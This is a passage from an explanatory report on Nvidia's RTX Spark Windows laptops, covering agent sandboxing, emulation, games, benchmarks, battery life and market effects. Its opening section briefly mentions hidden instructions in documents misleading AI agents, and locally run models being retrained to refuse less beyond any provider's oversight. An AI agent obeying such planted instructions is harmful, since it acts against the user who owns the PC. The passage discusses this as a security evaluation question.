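These documents explain how the protections should work but don't show that they hold up under attack. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a short guide for developers, similarly calls the descriptions of enforcement Microsoft's product claims. More convincing evidence would come from outside researchers who tried to escape the released containers and measured how often hidden instructions in ordinary documents misled the agents. At Microsoft's October event, Huang said that agents were a "nonstarter" without MXC. He had a commercial interest in the subject but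 was probably right about its importance.

### What changes when no provider sees the agent's work?

An open-weight model running on the PC can sort the invoices without the model's developer learning that they exist. Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026) promotes this privacy to developers who work with sensitive models and proprietary data.

Privacy is less complete when an agent switches between local and cloud models. If the local model can't reliably read a badly scanned invoice, the agent may send the invoice to a stronger model in the cloud. Removing names and account numbers first helps, but the prices a firm pays its suppliers can be confidential too. A user who needs strict privacy should turn off cloud models rather than rely on automatic routing.

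Running an AI model locally does not keep an agent's work private from an employer. Microsoft is connecting Windows agents to the services that companies use to manage PCs and detect security problems, so an IT department may be able to see which agent ran and which files it opened. This monitoring is sensible on a company laptop.

Running a model locally also removes a safeguard. A cloud provider can scan requests for signs of fraud or hacking, refuse them and close the customer's account. It can also notice when many customers' agents encounter the same malicious instruction, and change its model or filters. An open-weight model on a PC has no account to close. Its owner can retrain it to refuse less, and nobody can force the owner to update it.

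MXC does not replace this monitoring, because it protects the PC's owner from the agent but does not protect people the owner wants to harm. An owner who wants an agent to write fraudulent emails can give it permission to send them.

RTX Spark probably makes this problem only slightly worse for now, because people could already run many of the same models on gaming PCs and Macs, and the strongest models are still available only through their developers' services. But Nvidia, which sells the hardware for local models, says that one recent local model is catching up with leading cloud models from a few months earlier. If the gap shrinks, more capable agents would run where no provider can watch them.

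## How well do ordinary Windows programs and games run?

Most Windows programs run on an RTX Spark PC, either in an Arm version or through Prism, Windows' built-in emulator. The CPU does well with programs that can spread their work over many cores, but it is slower than current Apple and Qualcomm chips when the work depends on one core, as much web and office work does. In games, the GPU is about as fast as Nvidia's RTX 5070 for laptops, as long as the CPU can keep up. A few popular online games do not run at all. Battery life is much shorter than a MacBook Pro's.

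### How Prism translates a program

Suppose a game subtracts damage from a player's health and then checks whether the player is still alive. On an x86 processor, one instruction can read the health from memory, subtract the damage and write the result back. Arm processors do arithmetic only on numbers in registers, so they need three instructions to load the health, subtract the damage and store the result. Another instruction then jumps to the code for the player's death if the result is zero or less.

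Every program file has a header that identifies its instruction set. If the header specifies x86, Windows starts the program under Prism, which works roughly as follows:

1. Prism checks whether Windows has stored a translation of the code from an earlier run.
2. If not, it reads a block of x86 instructions, usually up to the next jump.
3. It writes a block of Arm instructions that does the same thing. 64-bit x86 code uses 16 general-purpose registers and Arm has 31, so each x86 register can have its own Arm register.
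4. The CPU runs the new block and moves on to the next one, which Prism translates if it has not done so already.
5. A Windows service saves the translated blocks on the drive for the next run.

Prism therefore translates a loop once, even if the CPU runs it a million times. Windows stores the translations separately for each program file and library, so a second program that uses the same library can reuse that library's translations.

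### Where does emulation lose time?

Some of the loss comes from translation. A program starts more slowly the first time, and a game may stutter when the player enters an area whose code has not run before. Later runs are smoother because much of the translated code is already saved on the drive.

Other performance losses remain no matter how often the program runs. The translated code usually has more instructions than the original. It also has more than a compiler would produce for a native Arm version, because the compiler works from the source code, which shows what the programmer was trying to do.

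The order of memory writes is another difficulty. Suppose one CPU core writes an image to memory and then sets a flag to signal to another core that the image is ready. x86 processors guarantee that the second core sees the two writes in that order. Arm processors may reorder them unless the program forbids it. A native Arm program forbids it only where the order matters, but Prism usually cannot determine which writes those are, so it also has to forbid many reorderings that would be harmless.

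Programs that generate code while running lose more speed under Prism. A web browser, for example, compiles a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page is open. An x86 browser produces x86 code, which Prism must then translate, and translations saved from earlier sessions help little with newly generated code. An Arm version therefore matters much more for a browser than for a simple program such as a calculator.

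Emulation mainly slows the work a game does on the CPU. The GPU never runs x86 code. The graphics driver compiles a game's shaders, the small programs that calculate each pixel, directly for the Nvidia GPU. Windows' own libraries also run as Arm code, even inside an emulated program.

### What did AVX support add?

AVX and AVX2 are extensions of the x86 instruction set that Intel introduced in 2011 and 2013. They let one instruction work on 256 bits at a time, for example by adding eight pairs of 32-bit numbers. Video editors, music programs and many newer games use them.

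Prism did not support AVX when Microsoft released it in 2024. Carefully written programs switched to older instructions when they detected that AVX was missing, but others failed to start or crashed. Microsoft began testing AVX and AVX2 support in late 2024 and released it to ordinary users in 2025.

AVX support mainly let more programs start, and didn't necessarily make them run faster. The N1X's CPU cores have vector registers only 128 bits wide, so Prism needs at least two Arm instructions for a typical 256-bit AVX instruction. An emulated program could run a little slower with AVX than with its older, non-AVX code.

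### Why drivers need Arm versions

In June, Huang promised that every program ever developed for Windows would run on the new PCs, according to WinFuture's *Nvidia-Chef über neue ARM-CPUs* (2026). This was an exaggeration. Windows 11 does not run the 16-bit programs of the early 1990s on any processor. On Arm, software that includes a driver is another exception, and it matters more in practice.

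A driver runs in the kernel, the part of Windows that controls memory and hardware. Prism works only with ordinary programs, which run outside the kernel and rely on it for those jobs. A driver may have to respond to signals from a device or change how the processor maps its memory, and x86 and Arm processors handle these tasks differently. Even if every instruction were translated perfectly, an x86 driver would still depend on x86 mechanisms that the chip doesn't have.

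A ten-year-old audio interface may therefore not work even if the music program does. Some scanners, measuring instruments and security programs can have the same problem. Many common devices avoid it by using a standard driver that comes with Windows.

Plug-ins can also fail because a program normally has to use the same instruction set throughout. An Arm version of a photo editor cannot load an x86 filter unless the editor's developers have built it to mix the two. Buyers are sometimes better off running the x86 version of a program under Prism, where it is slower but accepts all their old plug-ins. Microsoft advises people who depend on specialised drivers, plug-ins or older utilities to check compatibility before they buy a Surface Laptop Ultra.

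### Anti-cheat software

Online games use anti-cheat software to detect programs that, for instance, show opponents through walls. Many anti-cheat systems install a kernel driver, because a cheat that runs in the kernel can hide from anything outside it. Like any other driver, these need Arm versions. Prism can also cause problems, because in an emulated game the CPU runs newly generated code that is in none of the game's files. An anti-cheat system that checks for changes to the game's code in memory may flag this as tampering if its developers haven't allowed for Prism.

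The game itself can still be an x86 program. The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review* found Fortnite "perfectly playable" under emulation at a demonstration in June. Fortnite uses Easy Anti-Cheat, so the emulated game was probably running alongside a native anti-cheat driver.

The makers of three large anti-cheat systems announced support for RTX Spark before the launch. Timm's *Anti-Cheat-Technologien* reported in August that Electronic Arts' Javelin and Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat would follow Riot Games' Vanguard. This removes one obstacle for games such as Battlefield 6 and Valorant, but it does not guarantee that every game using these systems will work, because a studio may still have to add the new version, test it and allow Arm PCs onto its servers.

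In October, Chiappetta still listed some anti-cheat incompatibility among the platform's faults. The best-known missing game is Call of Duty, the most popular shooter from Microsoft, which owns the series' publisher, Activision. Schilling reported in *Spielen auf RTX Spark* that hundreds of games would have support at launch, but that Call of Duty would not follow until 2027. The delay is probably due at least in part to the series' own anti-cheat system, which uses a kernel driver.

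### What runs natively, under emulation or not at all?

The most widely used programs already have Arm versions, partly because Qualcomm's laptops gave developers a reason to make them. Adobe and the developers of Blender, a 3D graphics program, optimised their software for RTX Spark, according to Windows Central.

Games are far behind. TechSpot wrote before the launch that Windows games with Arm versions were still rare, with Kingdom Come: Deliverance II a major exception. Studios had little time to prepare, as Nvidia released a preview of its RTX Spark Toolkit in July, three months before the first sales. *Nvidia ebnet den Weg für Gaming mit Windows-on-Arm* (Schräer, 2026) explains that the toolkit lets developers compile Arm programs that use CUDA, Vulkan (a graphics interface) or OptiX (Nvidia's ray-tracing software). Nvidia has also announced a partnership with the Japanese publisher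 Sega, which may bring more native games.

The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Software | How it runs |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Office, Edge, Chrome, Photoshop, Blender | Native Arm versions |
| Kingdom Come: Deliverance II | Native Arm version |
| Pragmata, Fortnite | Under Prism in the June demonstrations |
| Most other x86 programs and games | Under Prism, with some exceptions |
| Games that use Vanguard, Javelin or Easy Anti-Cheat | Depends on whether the studio supports Arm PCs |
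| x86 plug-ins in a native Arm program | Fail unless the program can mix instruction sets |
| Devices and programs that need an x86 driver | Fail until the maker releases an Arm driver |
| Call of Duty | Expected in 2027 |

### How fast is the CPU?

The first results came from prototypes and were mixed. In a Geekbench listing, which measures performance on short everyday tasks, the 20-core chip beat most x86 laptop chips in both single-core and multi-core speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two variants of Nvidia's RTX Spark show up on Geekbench*. A prototype Surface Laptop Ultra also appeared in a leaked result from Cinebench 2026, which renders a 3D scene. According to Notebookcheck, it scored close to AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H, but noticeably behind Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's M5 Max in both single-core and multi-core speed.

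Tests of finished laptops mostly agree with the Cinebench leak. TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026) summarises ComputerBase's review of an Asus ProArt P16 and Hardwareluxx's review of a Surface Laptop Ultra. In Cinebench, the compression program 7-Zip and the test program AIDA64, the N1X ranked in the upper middle of the field. With a single thread (one sequence of instructions on one core), it was clearly slower than the Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's M5 and M6.

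TweakPC blames the age of the CPU cores, which are two to three generations behind. This explanation is more convincing than blaming Prism, because recent versions of Cinebench run on Arm without translation. Clock speed also matters. The N1X's faster cores run at up to 4.0 GHz, while Qualcomm's fastest X2 model reaches 5.0 GHz.

The N1X does better when a program uses all its cores. Chiappetta listed solid multi-threaded performance among its strengths and low single-thread scores among its faults. Twenty cores are a lot for a laptop, but exporting video or compiling a large program can use them all. The N1X does better still when rendering on the GPU. In Blender, its GPU was 20% faster than an Apple M6, according to TweakPC. This lead does not extend to Apple's Pro and Max chips, which have larger GPUs.

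Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* came to much the same conclusion, that Apple wins on the CPU and Nvidia on the GPU.

### Web and office work

The weak single-core speed is noticeable in the simplest programs. Most of the JavaScript on a web page runs on one thread, so the other nineteen cores help little while a complicated page loads. Many spreadsheet and word-processor operations also have steps that must run in order.

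Killian found web and office performance "underwhelming" on HP's OmniBook Ultra 16. Hellard (2026) wrote in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI* that low single-core performance and mediocre battery life held back what could have been a "game-changing laptop". The weaknesses are related and the laptops come from different makers, so the chip is a likelier cause than a fault in either laptop.

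The chip is "underwhelming" for its price. It leads most x86 laptops in Geekbench and will not feel slow in Word, but someone who mainly browses and writes could buy a more responsive machine for much less money.

### Game tests

Nvidia promises graphics on the level of an RTX 5070, a name it uses for two products. The desktop card has as many CUDA cores as the larger N1X and can draw about 250 watts. The laptop version has a quarter fewer cores and can draw up to about 100 watts. An N1X laptop is limited to about 80 watts for the CPU and GPU together, so only the laptop version is a realistic target.

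TweakPC concludes from the two German reviews that the N1X matches the RTX 5070 Laptop GPU except when the CPU limits the frame rate, but the individual results are more mixed.

| Game | Laptop | Settings given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gears of War: E-Day | Asus ProArt P16 | None | Up to 20% slower than an RTX 5070 Laptop GPU |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | Asus ProArt P16 | 4K, 30.5 GB assigned to the GPU | Faster than two GeForce laptop GPUs with 8 GB |
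| 007 First Light | Surface Laptop Ultra | 8 GB assigned to the GPU | 34.5 frames a second |
| 007 First Light | Surface Laptop Ultra | 62.5 GB assigned to the GPU | 60.1 frames a second |

Hardwareluxx also compared the Surface with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 in these three games and Control Resonant. The Surface was faster in three of the four games, and about 15% faster on average. None of the games averaged 60 frames a second at the settings Hardwareluxx chose. This seems to contradict the 60.1 frames a second in 007 First Light, which may come from a separate test with different settings.

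The Cyberpunk result is a weak argument for the N1X. The two GeForce GPUs lost because they ran out of memory at 4K, a resolution few people would choose on a laptop of this class. With more memory, both would probably have beaten the N1X, as TweakPC points out.

007 First Light ran 74% faster after Hardwareluxx assigned more memory to the GPU, although all the memory is physically the same. The game or the graphics driver apparently still treats the assigned part like the memory of a separate graphics card and moves data in and out when it is full. If frame rates are poor, this setting is worth checking before lowering the image quality.

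### Is the CPU or the emulator to blame?

For each frame, the CPU works out what has moved and tells the GPU what to draw, while the GPU draws the previous frame. The slower of the two sets the frame rate. TweakPC attributes the shortfall in Gears of War to an Arm CPU that cannot send work to the GPU fast enough. Either slow cores or Prism could cause this.

Nvidia says emulation reduces performance by 10 to 15 percent. The examples below assume that Prism lowers CPU speed by 15 percent and does not affect GPU speed.

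| CPU time per frame, native | GPU time per frame | Native | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 14 ms | 71 frames a second | 71 frames a second |
| 14 ms | 10 ms | 71 frames a second | 61 frames a second |

In the first game, the emulated CPU takes 9.4 ms, still less than the GPU, so the player notices no slowdown. In the second, the full slowdown is noticeable. A single percentage for all games is therefore misleading, and it also leaves out the stutter during a first run and the games that don't start. The loss is smaller at high resolutions, where the GPU has more to do, and larger in strategy games and crowded scenes, where the CPU has more to do.

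A good way to check Nvidia's figure would be to run the x86 and Arm versions of Kingdom Come: Deliverance II on the same laptop at a low resolution. A comparison with an Intel or AMD laptop cannot separate the slowdown caused by translation from the difference between the processors.

### Rendered and generated frames

Nvidia also promises 100 frames a second at 1440p (2,560 by 1,440 pixels). The effect on the player depends on DLSS, a set of AI techniques that produce part of the picture.

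DLSS upscaling renders each frame at a lower resolution, then uses an AI model and earlier frames to fill in the detail. At 1440p, "quality" mode renders 1,707 by 960 pixels, or 44% of the pixels in a full-resolution frame, and "performance" mode renders 1,280 by 720, or a quarter. The upscaled frames are real frames that respond to the player's input, although fine detail can flicker or smear.

With frame generation, the GPU renders two frames, and an AI model creates one or more whole frames to show between them. Movement looks smoother, but the game does not respond any faster, because the generated frames do not reflect any new input. The GPU also has to hold back the second rendered frame until it has shown the generated ones, which adds a short delay.

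| Generated frames for each rendered one | Rendered frames at 100 shown | Time between rendered frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 a second | 10 ms |
| One | 50 a second | 20 ms |
| Three | 25 a second | 40 ms |

Twenty-five rendered frames a second are too few for a fast shooter, even if the on-screen counter shows 100, but they may be tolerable in a slow adventure game.

Upscaling reduces the GPU's work, so the CPU has to prepare frames more quickly and its weakness becomes more visible. Frame generation adds frames that the CPU does not have to prepare, so it raises the displayed frame rate even when Prism slows the game down. An N1X laptop will therefore look best in comparisons that count generated frames.

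Nvidia's claim could still hold with generated frames, lighter settings or less demanding games, despite Hardwareluxx's averages below 60 frames a second. But those averages show that buyers should not expect 100 frames a second from new, demanding games at whatever settings they choose.

### Why do reviewers disagree about games?

Tom's Hardware concluded that gaming "isn't its strong suit", while TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* called the chip a great all-round package for people who want to play, create and write code on the go. Both articles appeared around the launch, so newer drivers are unlikely to explain their disagreement.

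They were more likely making different comparisons. The N1X is very fast for a thin laptop with built-in graphics, but it is slower than a thicker gaming laptop at the same price and runs fewer games. Hardwareluxx made the second comparison when it advised gamers that x86 systems usually offer a better balance of performance, compatibility and price.

The overall verdicts on the Surface differ in a similar way. In Gizmodo's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (2026), Barr considered it Microsoft's best laptop so far. In *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, Hardawar (2026) called it the most powerful Surface yet but found it still behind Apple. Both can be right, since Barr compares the laptop with earlier Surfaces and Hardawar compares it with a MacBook.

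Performance also depends on power limits, which each laptop maker sets. The leaked Surface prototype had a sustained limit of 80 watts and a short-term limit of 95, so a slimmer 14-inch model may not match the Surface's results.

### Does the battery last all day?

NVIDIA advertises "slim laptops that last all day". Microsoft says the Surface Laptop Ultra gets up to 12 hours of web browsing and 15 hours of video, which would meet that claim, but reviewers have been less impressed.

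| Reviewer | Laptop | Verdict on battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Hellard | Surface Laptop Ultra | Mediocre |
| TechRadar | Surface Laptop Ultra | "Drastically shorter than the MacBook Pro's" |
| Killian | HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | Mediocre |
| Chiappetta | RTX Spark platform in general | Decent |

The test conditions explain much of the gap between Microsoft's battery-life figure and the reviewers' results. Microsoft got its 15-hour figure by playing a film stored on the laptop, in 1080p at 24 frames a second, with the screen dimmed. In such a test, a small video decoder on the chip handles nearly all the processing, while the CPU cores and most of the GPU are idle. Ordinary use involves a brighter screen, several open programs and web pages that keep waking the CPU.

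Airlines generally require approval for batteries over 100 watt-hours, so laptop makers rarely go beyond 99. The table shows the most power a laptop with a 99 watt-hour battery could use on average, including the screen.

| Running time | Average power of the whole laptop |
|---|---|
| 15 hours | 6.6 watts |
| 12 hours | 8.3 watts |
| 8 hours | 12.4 watts |
| 1 hour 14 minutes | 80 watts |

A battery of that size seems able to power an eight-hour day of writing and browsing at 12 watts. It can't last through a day of rendering, gaming or heavy AI work, because the chip alone may use 80 watts. People who buy an RTX Spark laptop for those tasks, which are the best reasons to buy one, will need the charger most often.

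ComputerBase's *Wochenrück- und Ausblick* nonetheless called the chip's efficiency high when taken on its own (Hüber, 2026). This is compatible with mediocre battery life. Efficiency under load is the work the chip does per watt-hour, while battery life in light use depends mainly on how little power the laptop draws when nearly idle. A large chip with two dies, a lot of memory and a very bright screen all tend to increase that draw.

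Games may also run at lower frame rates on battery than with the charger connected. An unplugged laptop usually reduces its power limit to protect the battery and extend the running time, which lowers the GPU's clock speed. Light work slows much less because it seldom comes near the power limit.

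## What is the PC business worth to Nvidia, and whom does it threaten?

The PC chip adds very little to Nvidia's revenue. Data centres bring in about 93% of the company's sales, and even a million N1X chips a year would hardly change the total. Nvidia's main reason to sell the chip is to keep developers and individual users on its technology. Qualcomm and AMD face the most direct competition, while Intel is both a rival and a partner. By early December 2026 there was still no reliable count of how many RTX Spark PCs people had bought.

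### How large is the PC business?

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts revenue from everything else at about $8.2 billion.

PC chips belong to that remainder. In May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) began dividing its business into Data Center and Edge Computing, which includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. In its August results, NVIDIA (2026) listed RTX Spark among the Edge Computing highlights and described it as a partnership with Microsoft to "reinvent the Windows PC".

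| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Edge Computing | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | About $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

Nvidia does not publish a separate figure for PCs. It no longer publishes one for gaming either, as Andreadis (2026) pointed out in August in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*. So a successful laptop launch could be hard to distinguish from a good quarter for graphics cards or game consoles.

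Nvidia's revenue outside data centres was about 40% higher in the October quarter than a year earlier, after Edge Computing growth of 29% and 27% in the previous two quarters. RTX Spark may have contributed, even though the first laptops went on sale only nine days before the quarter ended, because Nvidia sells the chips to laptop makers, which need them well before launch. Other products could explain the increase just as well. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics industry, credits Nvidia's Blackwell products for the growth in the July quarter, before the laptops went on sale.

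Even if RTX Spark accounted for the whole $1 billion increase between July and October, it would have been less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

### What would a million chips bring in?

Nvidia has not published the N1X's price or how many it has sold. As an illustration, a million chips at $500 each would bring in $0.5 billion, which is about 0.4% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter and as much as its data-centre business earned in about ten hours.

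The next table applies the same assumed price to a whole year. It compares the result with Huang's estimate of 150 million laptops sold worldwide each year and with four quarters of revenue at the October level.

| Chips sold in a year | Share of all laptops | Revenue at $500 each | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.7% | $0.5 billion | 0.1% |
| 5 million | 3.3% | $2.5 billion | 0.5% |
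| 15 million | 10% | $7.5 billion | 1.6% |

The real price could easily be twice as high for the larger version of the chip, but doubling every revenue figure would not change the conclusion much. Between July and October, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by $19.6 billion. To bring in that much at $500 a chip, it would have to sell 39 million chips, slightly more than the number of laptops sold worldwide in a quarter.

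The table also overstates what Nvidia would gain, because some buyers of an RTX Spark laptop would otherwise have bought a gaming laptop with a separate Nvidia GPU. If half of the million buyers would have done so, and Nvidia would have earned $300 per GPU, the new chip would add $0.35 billion rather than $0.5 billion. MediaTek's share of the money would reduce the gain further.

### Why did Nvidia enter the market anyway?

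In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia did not expect big profits from PCs right away but wanted to stay in contact with individual users as AI spread to every device, according to a summary by Hwang, a reporter for the Korean publication DigitalToday. The Journal also reported that laptops were still a large enough business to deserve Nvidia's attention. It named gamers as one of the target groups, since they know Nvidia and will pay more for good hardware.

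The modest expectations seem accurate. In FactSet's transcript of Nvidia's August call with analysts, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress reviews the quarter at length, from cloud companies and AI laboratories to national computing projects, without mentioning PCs. The laptops went on sale less than two months later. If Nvidia had expected them to affect its results soon, Kress would probably have mentioned them.

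Attracting developers is a more convincing reason for Nvidia to sell PC chips than laptop profits, because CUDA software moves easily from these laptops to Nvidia's data-centre chips, which bring in far more money. Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity from its newest data-centre system, Vera Rubin, at $40 billion per gigawatt of capacity. That is $40,000 per kilowatt, and one recent data-centre GPU can draw about a kilowatt. If a developer's laptop project eventually led to one extra kilowatt of Nvidia equipment, that equipment would bring in as much revenue as 80 laptop chips at the assumed price.

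It is hard to know how often this would happen. Many developers already rent Nvidia GPUs in the cloud from whatever laptop they own, including MacBooks, and would keep doing so. Nvidia also cannot make enough data-centre chips for its existing customers. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, so any extra demand from laptop developers would matter mostly after that.

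Nvidia also wants to sell more of each computer. In a conventional gaming laptop, Nvidia sells the GPU and Intel or AMD sells the CPU, but Nvidia's RTX Spark platform includes both. Nvidia has already expanded this way in data centres, where it began with GPUs and then added networking, CPUs and complete racks. According to Kress, these additions and more powerful chips raised the revenue opportunity per gigawatt from about $18 billion in the Hopper generation to $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

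Nvidia's server CPUs, which use the Arm instruction set like the N1X, fit the same strategy. The first, Grace, had brought in more than $5 billion over the twelve months before the August call, and Nvidia expected its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. More Arm PCs should encourage developers to test their software on Arm, which could help the servers too, although most server software runs on Linux rather than Windows.

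The platform also includes software and models. Nvidia has optimised several open-weight models and agent programs for its PCs. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing such models, according to TechPowerUp's copy of Nvidia's press release, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. If the purchase goes through, someone could download a model from an Nvidia site and run it with Nvidia software on an Nvidia PC.

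### Is it a hedge against a data-centre slowdown?

Nvidia earns 93% of its revenue from data centres, which gives it a reason to develop other businesses. Some of its data-centre demand also depends on its own financial support. Kress expected roughly a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI laboratories that Nvidia would support with its own balance sheet, for example by backing their financing. If those laboratories ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose both sales and the money it had put at risk.

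But the PC business is far too small to make up for a serious slowdown in data-centre sales. To replace a tenth of the October quarter's data-centre revenue, Nvidia would have to sell more than 21 million N1X chips a quarter at $500 each, equivalent to over half the laptops sold worldwide in a quarter.

The two businesses could also decline together. If companies and investors lost interest in AI, fewer people would pay extra for a laptop designed to run it. The PC chip would be a better hedge if AI remained popular but moved from data centres to people's own machines. Nvidia's results show little sign of such a shift for now. In August Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and in November it raised the forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations in first earnings*).

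### What could keep sales low?

High prices are the most obvious obstacle. The first laptops started at $2,599.99, and many people spend less than half that on a PC. The memory shortage makes it harder to bring prices down. In August Kress described memory pricing as "extreme" and expected it to rise further in 2027. Nvidia expects the increases to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027.

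Kress said the AI build-out was causing much of the memory shortage. Nvidia's largest customers are therefore helping to push up the price of laptops that use its chip. A data-centre customer can often justify higher memory prices with the revenue it expects from AI services, but a student or freelance video editor can keep an old laptop for another year.

Factory capacity may be another limit. TSMC makes both the N1X and Nvidia's Rubin data-centre GPUs with 3-nanometre technology. If that capacity limits Nvidia's output, each wafer of laptop chips may take the place of more profitable data-centre chips. Nvidia would then have a reason to keep PC volumes modest even if people wanted to buy more. It has not said publicly how it divides its supply between PC and data-centre chips.

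### What does MediaTek gain?

MediaTek gets a place in expensive Windows PCs, where it had little presence before. Each laptop sold also promotes the company's ability to build a large, fast processor as well as phone chips.

Nvidia and MediaTek have not disclosed how they share the revenue. MediaTek might receive a payment per chip, a fixed fee for its design work, or both. If, for illustration, it received $100 of an assumed $500 per chip, a million chips would bring it $100 million, about 0.6% of its 2024 revenue of roughly $16.5 billion. That share is small, but it is several times the share of Nvidia's revenue that the full $500 million would represent.

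The wider partnership, which also covers data centres and cars, could be worth more than the laptops. According to Nvidia's November release, the data-centre part uses NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips connect to Nvidia's racks. MediaTek could use it to design custom AI chips for a cloud company that already has Nvidia equipment. A few such customers could be worth more than a million laptop chips.

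MediaTek also has its own laptop chips. In September it introduced the Dimensity CX C10 Max for Googlebooks, a new line of thin laptops from Google. TweakTown's *MediaTek unveils 3nm Dimensity CX C10 Max chip for Googlebook laptops* (2026) lists eight Arm CPU cores, an 11-core GPU and an NPU capable of 55 trillion operations a second. The N1X has more than twice as many CPU cores and a much larger GPU, so the Dimensity suits different buyers, those who want a light, simple laptop. MediaTek therefore doesn't depend on Nvidia for its future in PCs.

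### What did investors expect on 1 June?

Share prices moved as soon as Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark. Bary (2026) reported in *Arm's stock may be the biggest beneficiary of Nvidia's new AI effort* that Arm's shares were up 14% before the American market opened and that MediaTek's had risen more than 5% in Taiwan. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm shares were under pressure.

These price movements show what investors expected four and a half months before anyone could buy a laptop with the chip, and are not evidence of lost or gained sales. Premarket prices can also change quickly because fewer people trade then. Arm's shares had already more than tripled in 2026, so investors were expecting much more from the company than one PC chip could deliver.

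A rough calculation for Arm leads to the same conclusion. Arm licenses its designs and collects a royalty on each chip. If it received 5% of a $500 chip, a million chips would bring in $25 million, compared with total revenue of about $4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. A 14% rise in its share price therefore makes sense only if investors expected Arm PCs to become much more common, or were enthusiastic about anything connected with Nvidia.

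### Intel

Intel has the most to lose if Windows users move away from x86 in large numbers. Bloomberg described the N1X as an attempt to loosen the "stranglehold" of Intel technology on PCs. According to Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments, AMD supplied a little over a fifth of x86 laptop processors in the third quarter of 2025, which left nearly all the rest to Intel.

The immediate danger to Intel is small. Most of its laptop chips go into office and home computers that cost far less than an RTX Spark machine, and companies with old software or unusual drivers have good reasons to stay with x86. Intel is more exposed in expensive laptops for creative work, where an N1X replaces both the Intel CPU and the separate GPU.

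Intel's most unusual response is to work with Nvidia. In September 2025 the two companies announced that Nvidia would supply RTX GPU chiplets, small dies that fit into the same package as the CPU, for x86 PC systems-on-a-chip that Intel would build and sell. Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. The partnership is separate from the MediaTek project.

The first of these chips, Intel's Serpent Lake, could debut at the CES trade show in early 2028, according to a rumour Allan (2026) reported in June in *Intel CPU with integrated Nvidia RTX GPU rumored to arrive*. The history of the N1X is a good reason to treat rumoured launch dates with caution.

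Serpent Lake would avoid the N1X's main weakness for gamers, since x86 games would run without an emulator and existing anti-cheat drivers should work. If it performs well, people who want Nvidia graphics in a thin gaming laptop may have little reason to choose Arm. Nvidia would still benefit, but it would probably earn less per laptop than it does with its own complete chip. Having both projects protects Nvidia whichever instruction set Windows users prefer.

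### AMD

AMD faces a more direct threat in the small market for laptops with large shared memory. Machines with its x86 Ryzen AI Max chips went on sale first and still cost much less. AMD has responded by promoting its Ryzen AI Halo desktop against the DGX Spark.

AMD's chips cannot run CUDA. Unlike Intel, AMD has no agreement to put Nvidia graphics into its processors, and it is unlikely to want one because it designs its own GPUs. A developer who needs CUDA in a single-chip PC therefore cannot choose AMD.

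Most of AMD's laptop business is in cheaper machines than those that use the N1X. The Nvidia-Intel chips could eventually be a larger threat to AMD than RTX Spark, since they would combine x86 compatibility with CUDA and leave AMD with price as its main advantage.

### Qualcomm

Nvidia's arrival challenges Qualcomm most directly, because Qualcomm has been the main supplier of chips for Arm-based Windows PCs. But Qualcomm has much less PC business to lose than Intel or AMD. The research firm Canalys estimated that PC makers shipped about 720,000 machines with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips in the third quarter of 2024, or 0.8% of all PCs shipped that quarter.

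That figure is a rough guide to what Nvidia can expect. Qualcomm reached it soon after a launch that Microsoft promoted heavily, with laptops starting at around $1,000. RTX Spark machines have much better graphics but cost over twice as much, so selling a million in the first year would be respectable.

Nvidia and Qualcomm do not yet compete for most buyers. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2, which has faster single-core performance, is the better choice for someone who wants a light laptop for writing and browsing, while Nvidia's N1X is better for a 3D artist. If Nvidia released the smaller N1 for cheaper laptops, Qualcomm could lose buyers who want a modestly priced Arm laptop that can also play games.

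Nvidia's entry may also help Qualcomm. An Arm version of a program, plug-in or driver can often work on both companies' chips. Game studios and anti-cheat developers had limited reason to support Arm when Qualcomm was almost the only supplier, and Nvidia has more influence with them. Some of the software work done for RTX Spark should therefore also make Snapdragon laptops more useful.

### Apple

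Apple does not sell its processors to other companies, so Nvidia cannot take chip customers from it. Apple would lose business only if people bought a Windows laptop instead of a Mac. The research firm IDC put Apple's share of worldwide PC shipments at about 9% in the third quarter of 2025.

The MacBook owners most likely to switch are AI developers who need CUDA and 3D artists who use Nvidia's rendering software. Most others would give up battery life and single-core speed if they switched, and would have to change operating systems.

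Apple was improving its chips for AI before RTX Spark went on sale, most visibly with the new GPU circuits in the M5, but nothing shows that it did so because of Nvidia. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the data-centre service that handles some AI requests from Apple devices, now uses Nvidia GPUs, according to Nvidia's August results. Nvidia can therefore earn money from the AI requests of MacBook owners who never buy an Nvidia PC.

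### Arm

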